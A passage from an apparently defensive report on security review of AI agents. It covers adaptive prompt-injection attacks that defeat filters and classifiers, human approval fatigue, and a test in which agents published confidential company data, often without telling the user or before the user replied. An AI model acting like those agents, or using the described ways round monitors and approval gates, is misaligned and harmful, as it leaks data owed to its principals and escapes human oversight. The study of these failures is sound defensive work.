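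Reviewers in March 2026 probably did not routinely ask who might act on an agent's advice, which is another reason to count the Meta case as one a review would have missed.

The table also relies on hindsight in a second way, because it contains only failures. The same reviewer would have objected to many systems that never caused any trouble. Almost every assistant that reads and sends email breaks the Rule of Two, and most of them have no known victims. The verdicts are therefore some evidence of the benefits of review, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would have delayed a harmless product.

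### Defences against attackers who adapt

Where this report concludes that a review would have caught a failure, it is usually because the review would have limited the model's permissions or blocked ways for data to leave. Few of these conclusions depend on detecting hostile text, which has worked poorly whenever researchers let the attacker revise an attack after seeing it fail.

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* tested twelve published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The filters also made the systems substantially worse at their ordinary work.

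Newer models are still vulnerable. *BrowseSafe++* (October 2026), a benchmark, tested seven models with attacks on 1,024 browsing tasks. The original attacks succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise them over as many as 64 attempts, success rose to 31% against the most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 5, and to 95% against the least resistant. Corrupting an answer was much easier than making the agent change something. Against Sonnet 5, the revised attacks succeeded on 41% of tasks where the goal was a false answer and 8% where the goal was an action. Distorted summaries are a kind of false answer, and the redesigned Norwood assistant doesn't prevent them.

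In November, Google DeepMind researchers gave a team of AI agents up to 320 attempts per scenario to make a model use a tool unrelated to the user's request. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that the most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attacks in 66 of 100 scenarios, or 87 when only the first 150 attempts counted. Weaker Gemini models had attacked it without a single success in 150 attempts, so a test score depends on the attacker, and a good result may not hold against the next generation of attackers. The researchers had switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models, and the unwanted actions were often harmless ones that a model has less reason to refuse, so a real product should do better than these figures suggest.

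Results against fixed attacks need careful reading for the same reason. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with an automated safety check. The testers had developed those attacks against an older Claude model and did not revise them for the new ones. A company that reruns its stored attacks after every change of model is also testing against fixed attacks. This is worth doing, but the measurement is more like the one behind the 0.5% to 4% in *BrowseSafe++* than the one behind the 31% to 95%.

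Checks that don't depend on a model's judgement have been more reliable. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on a model eventually failed, the strongest after 247 to 277 rounds.

If a test produces no leaks in 15,000 attempts, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 3 in 15,000, or 1 in 5,000, by a standard rule of thumb. At that rate, 500 independent attempts would have about a 9.5% chance of producing at least one leak.

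The attackers in that study also typed their attacks directly to the model, whereas EchoLeak arrived in an email. Microsoft's link filter was an output filter too, and it failed because it didn't recognise one way of writing a link. An output filter blocks only what is on its list, so the reviewer has to test that list.

### How carefully people approve an agent's requests

Approval gates depend on people reading what they approve, and many don't. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, in which a research company replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

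The testers were not working on their own code and may have cared less about it than an engineer would at work. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in human reviewers performing poorly. But indifference alone does not easily explain the decline over a session, which fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as approval fatigue.

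In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are for routine commands, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people are willing to refuse when a request is rarer and easier to understand.

Software practitioners describe themselves as somewhat more careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 of them how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve them by default (respondents could pick more than one answer). More than three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These self-reports probably overstate how careful they are. One interviewee complained that close reading defeats the purpose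 of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

People outside the software industry also approve many excessive actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who reviewed each action individually approved 40% of those seven. Others first wrote their own standing rules. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions that were referred to them.

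Some participants may have liked the extra actions, since 88% of the first group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. More worryingly, about a third of them let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

The design of the approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so even an attentive person could not have judged it.

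The Norwood calculation assumed that managers would catch 90% of bad drafts, which now looks optimistic. If they caught only 13.6%, as the testers did, the chance of at least one leak would rise from about 39% to about 99%. A manager probably reads an email to a client more closely than a tester reads a command, so the actual chance should be between those two figures.

Automated checks can do some of this reviewing. In Anthropic's study, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It missed 12% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to fool it, and 7% after improvements. Like other classifiers, it is still vulnerable to adaptive attackers, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

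The sensible way to review an agent's requests is to let software handle the routine ones and keep human approval for a few irreversible actions. A colleague who didn't start the task may also be a better judge than the person waiting for it to finish, but the experiments above don't test that because participants supervised their own agents.

### Cyberhaven's publishing test

In November 2026, the data security company Cyberhaven reported that AI agents had disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated tasks, with no attacker involved. According to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), the researchers asked agents to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. The agents could read the internal documents they needed, along with board papers and customer data marked confidential.

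Cyberhaven tested five models. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, disclosed confidential information in 57 of 60 runs, and the other two did so in 30 of 40. In 16 of the open-weight runs, the agent made entire confidential files public. The agents often identified the material as confidential and published it anyway.

The simulated user was no help, because the researchers had programmed it to tell agents to use their own judgement. But in 69 of the 87 disclosures the agent never mentioned the confidential material to the user, and in 54 it published before the user had replied. An approval step outside the model would have held those 54 until someone answered. The reviewer could still have made a bad decision, especially if the agent's summary left out the confidential part.

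The 87% comes from one task at one imaginary company, where the agent had confidential files and the power to publish, so it is not an estimate of how often company agents leak. A reviewer would object immediately to giving an agent both. Software classified the results, and people checked only 29 runs. They agreed that information had become public in all 29, and agreed with the software's full classification in 26.

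Cyberhaven also has a commercial interest, because it announced a security product for agents on 5 November (Cyberhaven, 2026), less than four weeks before Business Quarter's article. It did not include the product in the experiment, so the results do not show that the product would have prevented the disclosures.

LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that in a study of workplace agents, those that completed more of their tasks often committed more privacy violations. If that holds generally, a company can't expect a more capable model to fix the problem.

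Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), two government AI safety institutes, recommend examining everything an agent does during a task, including what it retrieves and who it shares information with. A tester who read only the agent's final message could miss that it had published a confidential file earlier in the task. A reviewer could apply this by planting fake secrets in the files, running the product's ordinary tasks, and then searching for those secrets everywhere the agent can write.

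### The cost of review

Review delays the time savings from a new tool. If the Norwood assistant would save each of 200 account managers two hours a week, they would lose 1,200 hours during a three-week review, in addition to the reviewer's time. A sales director with a usage target will notice those lost hours much sooner than the benefit of preventing a breach.

Delay may also push staff to unapproved tools, as a ban can. *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure* (Goyal, 2026) argues that banning such tools increases a company's risk. *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026) reports that two thirds of workers use them.

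This is a good argument against a slow review that treats every tool alike, but a weaker one against review in general, since approving a tool without a review doesn't make it safe. Slow reviews may not explain the high use of unapproved tools, which people also choose out of habit or because the approved tool is poor. None of the published accounts of the twelve failures describes an employee who gave up waiting for a review.

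A company can use Meta's three properties to sort requests quickly and match the effort of each review to the risk. A tool with at most one of the properties might need only an entry in the inventory, which an administrator can make the same day. A tool with two would get a check of its sources, permissions and routes out. The full nine steps would apply to anything with all three, and to any agent that can do something irreversible in production. The last condition covers agents like Kiro, which the Rule of Two alone could have let through.

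Many of the checks that would have helped in these cases, such as changing one Google Workspace setting or looking for expired domains, take little work. Cleaning up years of old file permissions and testing against adaptive attackers take much more, but a company can reserve most of that work for systems that read outsiders' text and hold sensitive data.

A promised deadline would make it easier for staff to wait. GitLab, a developer-software company, says in its public handbook that it aims to validate an AI model in five business days if the supplier is an existing one and 15 if the supplier is new. It measures its turnaround only for open-source models, because it can't control how quickly other providers respond. Its validation covers performance, quality and compliance, so it isn't equivalent to the nine-step review. The published targets don't show how often GitLab meets them or how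 many serious problems its reviewers find.
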